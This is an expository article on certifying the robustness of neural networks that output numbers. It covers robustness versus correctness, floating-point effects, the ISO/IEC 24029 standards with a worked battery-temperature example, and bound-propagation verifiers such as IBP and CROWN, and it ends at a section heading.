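# Robustness certification for neural networks that perform numerical computation

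## What is certified when a network computes a number

Robustness certification produces evidence that a neural network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, or for all but a bounded fraction of that set. Engineers want this evidence where a bad output can do harm, as in driving, healthcare and power grids. Much of the research concerns classifiers that label images, but many networks output a quantity instead, such as a temperature forecast, a control setting or the solution of an equation. Users of these networks need to know whether the number changes little when the input changes slightly, and also whether the number is correct, which a proof of stability does not establish.

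A *certificate* is a proof or bound, produced by a stated procedure, showing that a network meets a stated property on a stated set of inputs.

### Networks as functions

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. Every unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most studied choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes one layer as f(Ax + b), where A holds the weights, b holds the biases and f is the non-linear function. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed mathematical function. With ReLU units, its graph consists entirely of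 flat pieces.

Bollig gives a network with three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the excess when x₁ is larger, so the formula is right for every pair of real numbers. Bollig also presents a network of the same shape with untidy weights (0.33, −0.1, 1.03 and so on). It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). This network seems to compute the maximum approximately, but three samples don't prove it.

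A classifier outputs one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. In a numerical task, the output itself is the answer. Regression predicts a quantity from data, such as a price or tomorrow's temperature, and interpolation fills in values between known ones. A network may also solve equations, taking the parameters of a problem and returning an approximate solution, or do exact arithmetic, where only one output is right. These tasks differ in how well anyone knows the right answer, from finding the larger of two numbers, which any calculator can do, to predicting next year's house prices, which no formula gives.

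### Properties and verifiers

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. In the notation of *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023), X is the input set, R is the set of outputs that the network produces on X, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The property holds if R lies inside Y. Some methods compute R exactly, while others compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain R. If the larger set lies inside Y, so does R.

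Let X be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, and suppose we require the look-alike network's output to lie within 0.1 of the true maximum for every pair in X. Two of Bollig's three samples are in X, and both pass. But the property is false, because the network returns 10.853 for (10, 0). An input in X that breaks the condition, such as (10, 0), is called a *counterexample*.

The network and the maximum function are both piecewise linear, so the largest error in the square occurs at a corner of one of the pieces. There are five corners to check, and the error is largest at (10, 0). In exact arithmetic, the network's output is therefore within 0.86 of the maximum everywhere in the square, and the list of corners is a small certificate of this bound. A certificate must specify its input set because no tolerance holds over the whole plane, where the error along the line x₂ = 0 grows without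 limit as x₁ increases.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to settle such questions and returns true, false or unknown. It is *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines completeness somewhat more strictly, requiring that a method report only real violations and never return unknown. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that a plain search for counterexamples counts as complete if it returns true whenever it finds none, because it never rejects a true property. Its "true" is not a proof, since the search may have missed a counterexample.

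The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides the main verification methods into two families. Constraint-based methods, also called complete verification in the literature, turn the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. Abstraction-based methods pass an infinite set of inputs through the network at once, using some approximation. Because the computed output set is too large, a sound method of this kind may report a false counterexample, one that the network never actually produces. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to detect this by running the network on the supposed counterexample and checking the output. A "true" verdict has no such quick check, so the user has to rely on the soundness of the verifier.

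### Local and global robustness

Verifiers most often check *local robustness*, which is defined for an input x and a radius ε. The *perturbation ball* is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Under the most common measure of distance, this ball is a box in which each coordinate may move by at most ε. A classifier is locally robust at x if it gives every input in the ball the same class as x. A numerical network is locally robust at x if, for every input in the ball, its output is within a tolerance δ of its output at x.

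Classifier robustness can also be stated in terms of numbers. A *margin* is the score that the network gives to x's own class minus the score of a rival class. Szász and colleagues state robustness as the requirement that no margin falls below zero anywhere in the ball. This requirement depends only on the sign of each margin, whereas a user of a numerical network cares about the size of the numbers.

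A local certificate covers one ball around a fixed input. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) points out that even many robust neighbourhoods imply nothing about unchecked ones. *Global robustness* removes the fixed centre. In the version Fukuda and colleagues use, a network is (ε, δ)-globally robust on a box of inputs if any two inputs in the box within ε of each other give outputs within δ of each other. Their example is an adaptive cruise controller, whose actions should not change drastically when the surroundings barely change.

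This idea is hard to apply to classifiers, because almost identical inputs can have different labels wherever two classes meet. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) judges the plain global property too strong for practical use and proposes a probabilistic one. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), only "very artificial functions" satisfy the plain global property if they use several classes, since the classes must be separated by a strip in which either label is acceptable. To avoid this problem, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class meaning "cannot certify", and the 2024 work on global robustness considers only inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions and concludes that the field still lacks a precise one.

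Numerical outputs mostly avoid this difficulty because they can change gradually, while a label has to change abruptly. Checking the global property still takes a lot of computation. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found it significantly harder to check than the local one, and most methods have to analyze two copies of the network at once.

A *Lipschitz constant* gives the same information as a single number, L. The output changes by at most L times the change in the input, so a network with Lipschitz constant L is (ε, Lε)-globally robust for every ε.

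### Stability and correctness

None of these definitions refers to the correct output. Fukuda and colleagues describe local robustness as requiring a network to predict perturbed inputs "correctly", but their formal definition only compares the network's outputs with each other. *Correctness* is a different property, which requires the output to equal a reference value or lie within a stated error of it.

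Two tiny networks show how far apart the properties can be. One has two units and computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first term is x and the second is zero. If x is negative, the first is zero and the second is −x. The output is therefore exactly |x| for every real x. The other network has all weights equal to zero and a bias of 5, so it outputs 5 for every input.

A network that outputs 5 for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it passes every local and global robustness test at any radius and tolerance. But if its task is to compute |x| for inputs between −10 and 10, it is correct only at −5 and 5, and its error elsewhere is as large as 5. A network that computes |x| exactly has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it fails a test that requires the output to change by no more than 0.05 when the input changes by 0.1. Ranking the two networks by robustness alone would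 therefore favor the constant one, which is useless for computing |x|.

Correctness implies some stability. If the reference function has Lipschitz constant L and the network is within e of it everywhere, the network's output can vary by at most Lε + 2e over a distance ε. Stability can extend correctness from one input to its neighbours, but only if the network's output at that input has been checked against the reference function. If the network has Lipschitz constant K and is within e of the reference function at the checked input, it is within e + (K + L)ε of it at every input up to ε away.

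So much work has gone into stability mostly because correctness is hard to specify for images. As Bollig observes, a person who could state precisely when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Correctness is often easier to specify for numerical tasks. The maximum of a list is a member of the list that no other member exceeds. A sorting network is correct if its outputs are a rearrangement of its inputs in ascending order. For an equation, one can substitute the proposed solution and compute the residual. Regression is closer to the image case, because the reference is known only where somebody has taken a measurement.

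### Floating-point arithmetic

Everything so far has assumed exact real numbers, but computers usually approximate them with floating-point numbers. A binary floating-point number is a whole number with a limited number of binary digits, the *significand*, multiplied by a power of two. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives the limit as 24 digits in single precision (32-bit numbers), 53 in double precision (64-bit numbers), and 8 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format introduced with machine learning in mind. Weights such as 0.1 and 0.33 have no finite binary form, so the computer rounds them when it stores them, and the stored look-alike network already differs slightly from the one on paper.

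The sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually has too many digits for the format. The IEEE 754 standard requires the computer to return the exact result rounded to the format, by default to the nearest number or, in a tie, to the one with an even significand. If the result is neither too large nor too small for the format, the relative error of one operation is at most the *unit roundoff*, which is 2^−p for a format with p binary digits of precision. This is about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision, 1.1 × 10^−16 in double precision and 0.4 per cent in bfloat16.

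Small rounding errors in individual operations can produce a large error in the final result. For example, evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision gives 0 instead of 1. The format can represent 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. The sum 16,777,217 lies halfway between them, and the tie rule rounds it down to 16,777,216, a relative error of about one part in 17 million. The subtraction is then exact and gives 0. Double precision can represent 16,777,217, so there the same expression gives 1, as Szász and colleagues note. Single precision also gives 1 if the order changes to 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, because floating-point addition is not *associative*, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

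Rounding can also cause errors inside a network. With inputs 1 and −2^24, Bollig's exact maximum network outputs 0 in single precision, although the larger input is 1. The first unit computes 1 + 2^24, which rounds to 2^24, and the last unit contributes −2^24, so the two cancel. In double precision the network outputs 1. The proof that the formula gives the maximum of any two real numbers remains valid, but the single-precision program is still wrong. The |x| network doesn't have this problem because changing a sign and adding zero require no rounding.

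The programmer does not always choose the order of the additions, either. Every unit in a network computes a sum, often a long one, and Boldo and colleagues explain that fast software splits long sums into blocks. Block size may depend on the processor's cache, the width of its vector unit or how many cores are free at that moment, so the result can differ between machines and even between runs on one machine. They also warned in 2023 that machine-learning hardware often lacks clear documentation of its arithmetic, which makes it very difficult to prove anything about a program that runs on it. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* is a longer tutorial on the subject.

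"The network" can therefore mean two things. The *real-arithmetic network* is the mathematical function, computed without rounding. The *deployed network* is what actually runs, with a given number format, order of operations, software and hardware. When the order of operations can vary, Szász and colleagues treat the deployed network's output as a set of possible values. A proof about one network does not automatically cover the other. A *false certificate* is one that an actual execution of the deployed network contradicts.

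In very small cases, a user can test every input instead of relying on theory. Boldo and colleagues recommend this for a function of one 32-bit variable, which has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. With three such variables, there are 2^96 inputs, or roughly 8 × 10^28, which is too many to test.

### The kinds of evidence

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), an overview from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts the evidence into three groups, though its definition of robustness is much broader than those above. Statistical methods show whether a measured quantity reaches a threshold, such as a permitted number of defective units. Formal methods show whether a property can be proved over the whole domain of use, and empirical methods show whether behaviour was satisfactory in the scenarios tested. According to the overview,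 tests are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee anything, and formal methods usually need approximations to handle large networks.

For a network that computes numbers a finer list is more useful, since two proofs with the same wording may concern different objects.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Standards document | What should a supplier state, and what kind of support should the statement have? |
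| Proof about the real-arithmetic network | Does the function meet the property on every input in the set, if nothing rounds? |
| Proof about the deployed network | Does the program meet it, in its own number format and order of operations? |
| Counterexample or refuted certificate | Is there an input or an execution that breaks the property? |
| A posteriori error bound (a limit on the error of one computed answer, obtained by examining that answer) | How far from the truth can this one number be? |
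| Mathematical limit | Can any network or algorithm be both accurate and stable on this problem? |
| Statistical estimate | What fraction of inputs from a stated distribution may break the property, and with what confidence? |
| Engineering report | What happened when a team used these methods on a real system? |

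## What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

A joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC writes the 24029 series, which explains how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Compliance is voluntary. Part 1 (2021) is the overview mentioned above. Part 2 (2023) is an International Standard on formal methods, and Part 3 is a draft standard on statistical methods. In May 2024 the committee received a proposal for ISO/IEC 24029-5, which would apply the methodology to other AI algorithms.

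An organization that claims to follow one of these standards has to meet every requirement that applies to it, marked by "shall", but can depart from recommendations, marked by "should". Part 1 is a technical report, so it gives background and contains no requirements.

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", and the draft of Part 3 repeats the definition. Robustness is therefore relative to the system's existing performance, so a network that is inaccurate without noise and equally inaccurate with it counts as robust.

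### Part 1: the workflow and two formal goals

Part 1 describes a typical assessment in six steps:

1. State the robustness goals, the metrics and the criteria for the decision.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol covering their rationale, design, data, analysis and record-keeping.
3. Conduct the tests in the real world, in simulation or in both.
4. Analyze the outcome with the metrics from step 1.
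5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the network meets the objective. If it doesn't, return to whichever earlier step needs repair.

The goals have to be specific. According to Part 1, "robust to inputs dissimilar to those in training" is too vague because a network may comply fully or not at all depending on which dissimilar inputs the tester picks. Step 6 is more lenient, since it lets a team whose network fails change the metrics as well as the network. A pass therefore means little unless the records show what changed between attempts.

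Statistical and empirical methods both rely on observation, but Part 1 separates them by whether another team could reproduce the result. A statistical method computes a measure on a specified dataset, while an empirical method, such as a field trial, may include subjective judgement. Evaluators usually need both, and no single method assesses robustness as a whole. For statistical tests, the evaluator also chooses the trained model's settings, including its numerical precision, so two number formats can count as two test conditions.

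For formal methods, Part 1 names two goals, *interpolation stability* and *maximum stable space*. Interpolation stability is the one aimed at numerical tasks. Its most natural reading is that the output must not vary too much anywhere between the points where someone knows the answer. Consider a small invented network that should interpolate between the value 10 at x = 1 and the value 12 at x = 2:

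8 + 2 ReLU(x) + 300 ReLU(x − 1.4) − 600 ReLU(x − 1.5) + 300 ReLU(x − 1.6)

It gives exactly 10 and 12 at the two known points. It also gives 10.4 at 1.2 and 11.4 at 1.7, as a straight line would. But at 1.5 it gives 41, because the last three terms form a narrow spike between 1.4 and 1.6. A tester who samples a few points can easily miss the spike.

Part 1 pairs interpolation stability with *uncertainty analysis*, which computes the range of the output when the input is known only to lie in some range. For inputs from 1 to 2, this network's outputs run from 10 to 41, so the analysis shows the spike.

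Such a check gives some information about correctness if the property sets absolute limits taken from a reference, but none if it only limits how much the output varies. Suppose the team removes the spike and adds 100 to every output. The new network returns 110 and 112 at the known points, which is badly wrong, but its output varies by only 2 over the interval, so it passes any test that limits variation to 3. It would fail if the property instead required every output to lie between 9 and 13.

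Maximum stable space is the largest region in which the output stays acceptable. The original network's output stays within 1 of its value at x = 1 for inputs up to about 0.4007 away, just past where the spike begins. Without the spike, the distance would be 0.5. Part 1 lists solvers, optimization and abstract interpretation as ways to prove such a property.

### Part 2: what a formal claim must contain

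Part 2 of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out three stages for a formal assessment. The analyst builds a mathematical model of the system, states a requirement mathematically, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The model should capture precisely all possible behaviours of the system. Read strictly, this rules out modelling a deployed network only by its real-arithmetic version. However, the passage is in the introduction and is not binding.

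The central concept is the *domain*, the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. For a face-recognition system, these might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a permitted range of viewing angles. A domain "shall" be based on clearly defined attributes. The organization "should" also specify the domain fully enough for the system to do its task, keep the attributes bounded in the robustness specification, and train on data that represent the inputs the network will receive in use.

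Part 2 uses "bounded domain" in an unusual sense, to mean a set with finitely many objects. The 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 60 therefore form a bounded domain, while all real temperatures between 0 and 60 °C form an unbounded one, even though every value lies within limits.

Part 2 then defines four properties:

- *Stability* is the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change.
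- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
- *Relevance* ranks the inputs by their impact on the output.
- *Reachability* concerns an AI agent acting in an environment, and describes whether the agent can get into a given set of states.

Stability and sensitivity are two ends of one scale, and a useful network needs some of each to ignore noise and respond to real changes. A note in the published standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition it accompanies. This looks like an editing mistake, because the corresponding note in the 2022 draft described sensitivity as responding to informative change.

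A stability property can be closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open-ended ("what is the largest stable domain?"). These forms closely match the two formal goals of Part 1. Anyone who wants to prove that a network keeps performing under noise "shall" state a stability property. The same clause advises against using one on a chaotic system, where tiny input changes properly lead to large output changes. A network that forecasts such a system accurately would therefore fail a strict stability test.

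Part 2 gives an example of a local property in which a network must recognize a car in every rotation of an image by up to 5 degrees. Global properties are easier to write when each input has a physical meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft. This helps with networks that take sensor readings as input, because an engineer can usually state the valid range of each reading.

Part 2 covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis (for deterministic and non-deterministic environments) and model checking. It describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network but sometimes difficult to scale.

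ISO/IEC 24029 also spreads the checks over the life of the system. During design, developers identify the features the network recognizes and check separability. During verification and validation, they cover parts of the input domain and measure the impact of perturbations. A clause on deployment covers changes in arithmetic and reordered expressions. Once the system is in operation, the checks cover robustness on the domain of operation and changes in robustness over time.

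### Part 3: duties in the draft

Work on Part 3 began in August 2023, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, the project record from DIN, the German standards body. The committee registered Part 3 as a Draft International Standard on 2 December 2025. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, the latest stage listed by Serbia's standards institute. Under ISO's stage codes, the committee can then approve the text as a final draft, call another ballot, send it back for more work or delete the project.

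The duties below come from the text that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in December 2025, and they may change before publication. The wording of Part 2 changed between its 2022 draft, which said only that a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes to be of practical use, and the published standard, which uses "shall".

| Life-cycle stage | Draft requirements ("shall") | Draft recommendations ("should") |
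|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document robustness objectives and metrics; define thresholds and justify them | Start from the intended domain; describe the type, variability and intensity of each challenge |
| Design and development | Describe the data; set a threshold if none exists yet; set further ones for newly found risks | |
| Verification and validation | Cover the domain as far as possible with representative data; test each part against its threshold; test perturbations singly where possible and in meaningful combinations | Keep test data independent of training data in meaning |
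| Deployment | In assessing a change of arithmetic, consider each operator and any reordering of expressions, where applicable | Use statistical methods to check that changed arithmetic or software does not break the thresholds |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and recheck the same thresholds, as often as the risk demands | |
| Continuous learning | Test the updated network on both the new and the previous data distribution; keep the results | |
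| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original verification and validation; document how the network and the domain have changed | Use data that represent the domain at that time |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment for the benefit of successor systems |

Before any statistical assessment, the organization must also document the intended domain and state whether it is testing robustness inside or outside that domain. If the method requires it, the organization must describe how the network should respond to a perturbation. It must also justify its choice of datasets.

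Fixing the threshold before the assessment makes it harder to move after a failure. But the draft allows a team that sets no threshold at inception to set one during design, taking into account a baseline evaluation of performance. By then the team may know roughly what the network can do, and only the written justification guards against choosing a threshold that the network will meet.

The deployment clause is the most relevant to the floating-point problem. Engineers often move a trained network to different hardware, with fewer bits per number or a new software library. The draft recommends assessing the effect of this change but doesn't require it. An organization that does the assessment must account for individual operators and reordered expressions where applicable. This requirement covers the mechanism behind the earlier single-precision examples.

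A statistical check can miss rare failures. For example, a test set of whole numbers between −100 and 100 would not reveal the single-precision failure of Bollig's maximum network. The check can find this failure only if the documented domain and the test data both include very large numbers.

Parts 2 and 3 also use the same words differently. The draft of Part 3 defines stability as the ability to produce an invariant output under specified perturbations. This definition suits a label, but a temperature estimate will nearly always change slightly when its inputs change. For a numerical network, the draft's definition of sensitivity, the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, is closer to local robustness. A supplier who reports "stability" therefore needs to cite the part whose definition applies.

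### The five kinds of measure

The draft describes five ways to measure robust behaviour.

To measure the **performance drop**, the tester applies the same metric under expected and unexpected conditions and takes the difference. For regression, the metric might be the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring sign). The system "shall" count as robust on the chosen property if the drop is smaller than the threshold.

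In a **targeted test**, the tester makes a specific change to each input, states how the network should respond, and counts failures. In one example from the draft, the tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the network's confidence in a positive sentiment does not fall. Some of these tests only compare outputs with each other, so nobody has to supply the right answers.

**Separability.** This approach estimates the size of the smallest perturbation that could change the network's decision. The draft cites a method that estimates a local Lipschitz constant using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with unusually large or small values. The result is an estimated lower bound, which is not guaranteed to hold. The draft recommends it for comparing networks but advises against using it alone as an absolute measure.

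In statistical reliability engineering, the tester estimates the probability that the network violates a property and compares it with a critical probability set beforehand. The draft states that these methods are not sound. It also includes two measures of uncertainty in this category. One is the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and records how much the output varies.

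**Curvature.** According to the draft, if the data lie on a smooth, lower-dimensional surface, a simpler output surface indicates a more robust network. Here too, it recommends using curvature only for comparison.

The constant network from the previous section does well on all of these measures when they are used to assess stability. If sensor noise changes the reading but not the true value, the network's error doesn't rise, so its performance drop is zero. It also passes every targeted test for invariance, has zero probability of violating a stability property, and has no curvature. If its task is to compute |x|, a targeted test that requires the output to rise from 8 to 9 when the input does would show that it is wrong, as would an ordinary measurement of accuracy.

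The draft separates robustness from performance. It treats performance as an existing property that robustness builds on, and equates performance with "functional correctness" in ISO/IEC 25059, a related standard on the quality of AI systems. A robustness assessment under the series therefore assumes that accuracy has been shown separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a network to estimate the temperature in the core of a battery cell, where a sensor won't fit. The inputs are the temperatures of the cell's surface and the surrounding air. All the numbers in this example are invented.

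When heat flows steadily outwards and the inside of the cell resists the flow half as strongly as the path from surface to air, the core temperature is

surface + 0.5 × (surface − air)

With the surface at 40 °C and the air at 20 °C, the formula gives a core temperature of 50 °C. Real cells deviate from the formula, so the company trains the network on data from laboratory cells with a probe in the core. The formula is still useful for choosing thresholds. The documented domain covers surface temperatures from 0 to 60 °C and air temperatures from −10 to 45 °C.

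In step 1 the team sets these limits:

| Check | Threshold (invented) | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in normal conditions | Mean absolute error of at most 1.0 °C | Needed for the battery's cooling control |
| Each reading off by up to 0.5 °C | Estimate moves by at most 1.5 °C anywhere in the domain | The formula itself moves by up to 1.0 °C |
| Surface sensor reads 0.4 °C low | Mean absolute error rises by at most 0.8 °C | The formula's answer falls by 0.6 °C |
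| Noise and low reading together | Mean absolute error rises by at most 1.0 °C | Random noise partly averages out |
| Both readings rise by 1 °C | Estimate rises by 0.5 to 1.5 °C in at least 99% of tests | The formula's answer rises by 1.0 °C |
| Change of number format | Estimate changes by at most 0.1 °C on the test set | Leaves room within the noise limit |

The second row shows why a stability threshold needs a justification. A network that computed the formula perfectly would fail a limit of 0.8 °C, even though that limit might look safer than 1.5 °C because it is stricter.

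In step 2 the team writes the protocol. It plans a formal proof for the noise limit, statistical tests on laboratory data for the other rows, and a field trial in which a few instrumented batteries run in vehicles. It also splits the 1.5 °C between the network's response to changed readings and rounding error. If the real-arithmetic network moves by at most 1.3 °C, and the deployed network always stays within 0.1 °C of it, the deployed network moves by at most 1.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.5 °C. The 0.1 counts twice because rounding can affect the output both before and after the readings change.

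Suppose a verifier proves the 1.3 °C bound in step 3 and the laboratory tests pass. The team then tries to deploy the network in bfloat16 to save power. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so a surface reading of 40.125 °C is stored as 40 °C. This rounding alone lowers the formula's answer by about 0.19 °C, which breaks the 0.1 °C limit before the network does any arithmetic. In steps 4 to 6, the team records the failure and goes back to planning. It returns to single precision, repeats the tests and finds that the largest difference is far below 0.1 °C.

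The network now meets every threshold, but the proof and the test together don't amount to a proof about the deployed network, because the 1.3 °C bound covers every input in the domain and the 0.1 °C figure covers only the test set. For that, the team would need to prove a bound on the rounding error over the whole domain.

After release, the company collects field data and checks the same thresholds again, more often if overheating would be dangerous. If it starts selling batteries in a region where the air reaches 50 °C, that temperature is outside the documented domain, so the earlier evidence doesn't cover it.

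### What following the series establishes

A company that follows the series properly can show which inputs it considered, which disturbances it tested, what limits it chose and why, and whether the network met them. An outsider can then challenge a particular assumption, such as the 0.5 °C of sensor noise, which would not be possible if the company stated only that the network "is robust".

The series does not set the limits. Part 1 calls the evaluation of robustness case-specific, and the draft of Part 3 leaves each threshold to be set according to the task, domain, use and accepted good practice. One company could let its battery temperature estimate change by 1.5 °C and another by 15 °C, and both could document a reason. A universal threshold would hardly make sense, since no single number suits both battery temperatures and house prices. But a buyer learns little from the claim "robust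 according to ISO/IEC 24029" without the thresholds.

A network can be robust under the series and still be incorrect. Suppose a battery network's output is always 5 °C below the core temperature given by the formula. It passes every row of the table except the first, which is the accuracy requirement. If the surface sensor reads 0.4 °C low, for example, the error grows from 5 to 5.6 °C, which is within the permitted rise. The accuracy requirement concerns performance, which the series takes as its starting point.

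A network can meet a limit on average error and still make large errors on some readings. If it is exact on 95 per cent of the test readings and wrong by 10 °C on the rest, its mean absolute error is 0.5 °C, and it passes the first row. The draft's requirement to test each part of the domain against its own threshold helps if the team divides the domain finely enough to isolate the region where the errors occur.

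### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It gives a presumption of conformity to systems that meet harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU cites in its Official Journal. An international standard on the same subject does not automatically have this status.

The series has European connections, but they don't establish that the AI Act standards on accuracy and robustness rely on it. ISO/IEC prepared Part 2 in collaboration with JTC 21, the European committee on artificial intelligence, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1 in 2023. StandICT, a European project that tracks standards work, lists the draft of Part 3 under the artificial intelligence topic of the EU's rolling plan for ICT standardisation. A supplier who wants to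 use a 24029 assessment as evidence under the Act would have to identify a harmonised standard that refers to ISO/IEC 24029 or argue directly that the assessment meets the Act's requirement.

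## Formal proofs about the real-arithmetic network

The battery team in the worked example needed a proof that its network's estimate changes by at most 1.3 °C when each reading is off by up to 0.5 °C. The domain contains infinitely many pairs of real-valued readings, so a verifier has to reason about whole sets of inputs. The methods below all do this, and they treat the network as a function of exact real numbers.

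A small network shows how they differ. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 2.5. The claim is true, because the largest possible output is 2, but only some of the methods can prove it.

| Method | Upper limit on y | Proves y ≤ 2.5? | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 4 | No | No |
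| Linear relaxation | 3 | No | No |
| Lipschitz constant, from the centre | 2.83 | No | No |
| Solver encoding | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Branch and bound | 2 | Yes | Yes |

### Interval bound propagation

*Bound propagation* computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer's values. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers for each unit.

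*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the calculation in terms of boxes, each with a centre c and a half-width r in every coordinate. A layer with weights W and bias b turns a box into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each entry of W. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends of each interval.

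In the example, the input box has centre (0, 0) and half-width 1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have centre 0 and half-width 2, so they lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, the values lie between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4.

The limit of 4 is valid but loose. To reach it, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both have to equal 2, which would require x₁ = 2. IBP cannot rule this out because the intervals don't record the inputs that the two units share.

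The result is also a local robustness certificate. The network outputs 0 at (0, 0), so its output changes by at most 4 when each input moves by up to 1. A tighter bound on y would certify a smaller change. IBP is attractive mainly because it takes little compute, about as much as running the network twice.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each unit with linear functions of earlier values, so it can track shared inputs. Two well-known versions are CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that DeepPoly stores two numbers and two linear expressions for each unit.

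The verifier first finds limits l and u on the input z of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. In both cases the unit is linear and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the sign of z is undecided, and the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. If a network's only non-linear units are ReLUs, the undecided ones are the only source of error, as *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) points out.

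Both units in the example are undecided, with l = −2 and u = 2, so each upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which improves the limit from 4 to 3, but this still isn't enough to prove the claim. At (1, 0) the relaxation allows an output of 3, while the network outputs 2.

For a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each unit with one of its linear bounds, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) calls this step back-substitution. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier replaces a unit with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if its coefficient is negative.

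This produces a linear function a·x + c that is never below the network's output on the input box. If the box has centre x₀ and half-width ε, the maximum of this function is

a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … )

In the example a = (1, 0), c = 2 and ε = 1, which again gives 3.

The slope α of the lower line also affects the result. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives both lines the same slope. In the example that slope is 1/2, and the lower limit is y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1. CROWN allows α = 0, which gives the exact minimum, y ≥ 0. Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26 per cent larger with CROWN than with Fast-Lin in their experiments.

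Sometimes the best slope is neither 0 nor 1. For x between −1 and 1, consider the network

ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5

The input to the second ReLU is never negative, so the network computes ReLU(x) − x/2, which equals |x|/2 and has a minimum of 0. Relaxing the first ReLU with slope α gives the lower bound (α − 0.5)x, whose smallest value is −0.5 if α is 0 or 1 and 0 if α is 0.5. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) describes this method in an application to power grids. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof remains valid wherever the search stops.

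CROWN also handles smooth units such as tanh, which are common in networks that approximate smooth functions. Between 0 and 1, the graph of tanh bends downwards, so it lies above the line joining its ends and below any of its tangents. This gives, for example, 0.76z ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.79z + 0.07. If the range of z contains 0, the verifier can use as its upper bound a tangent that passes through the left end of the graph.

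The method scales well enough that Zhang and colleagues produced a certificate for a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on a single CPU core. But neither IBP nor linear relaxation is complete. When the limit is too loose to prove a claim, as in the example, the verifier can only return "unknown" unless it has another method to try.

### Encoding the network for a solver

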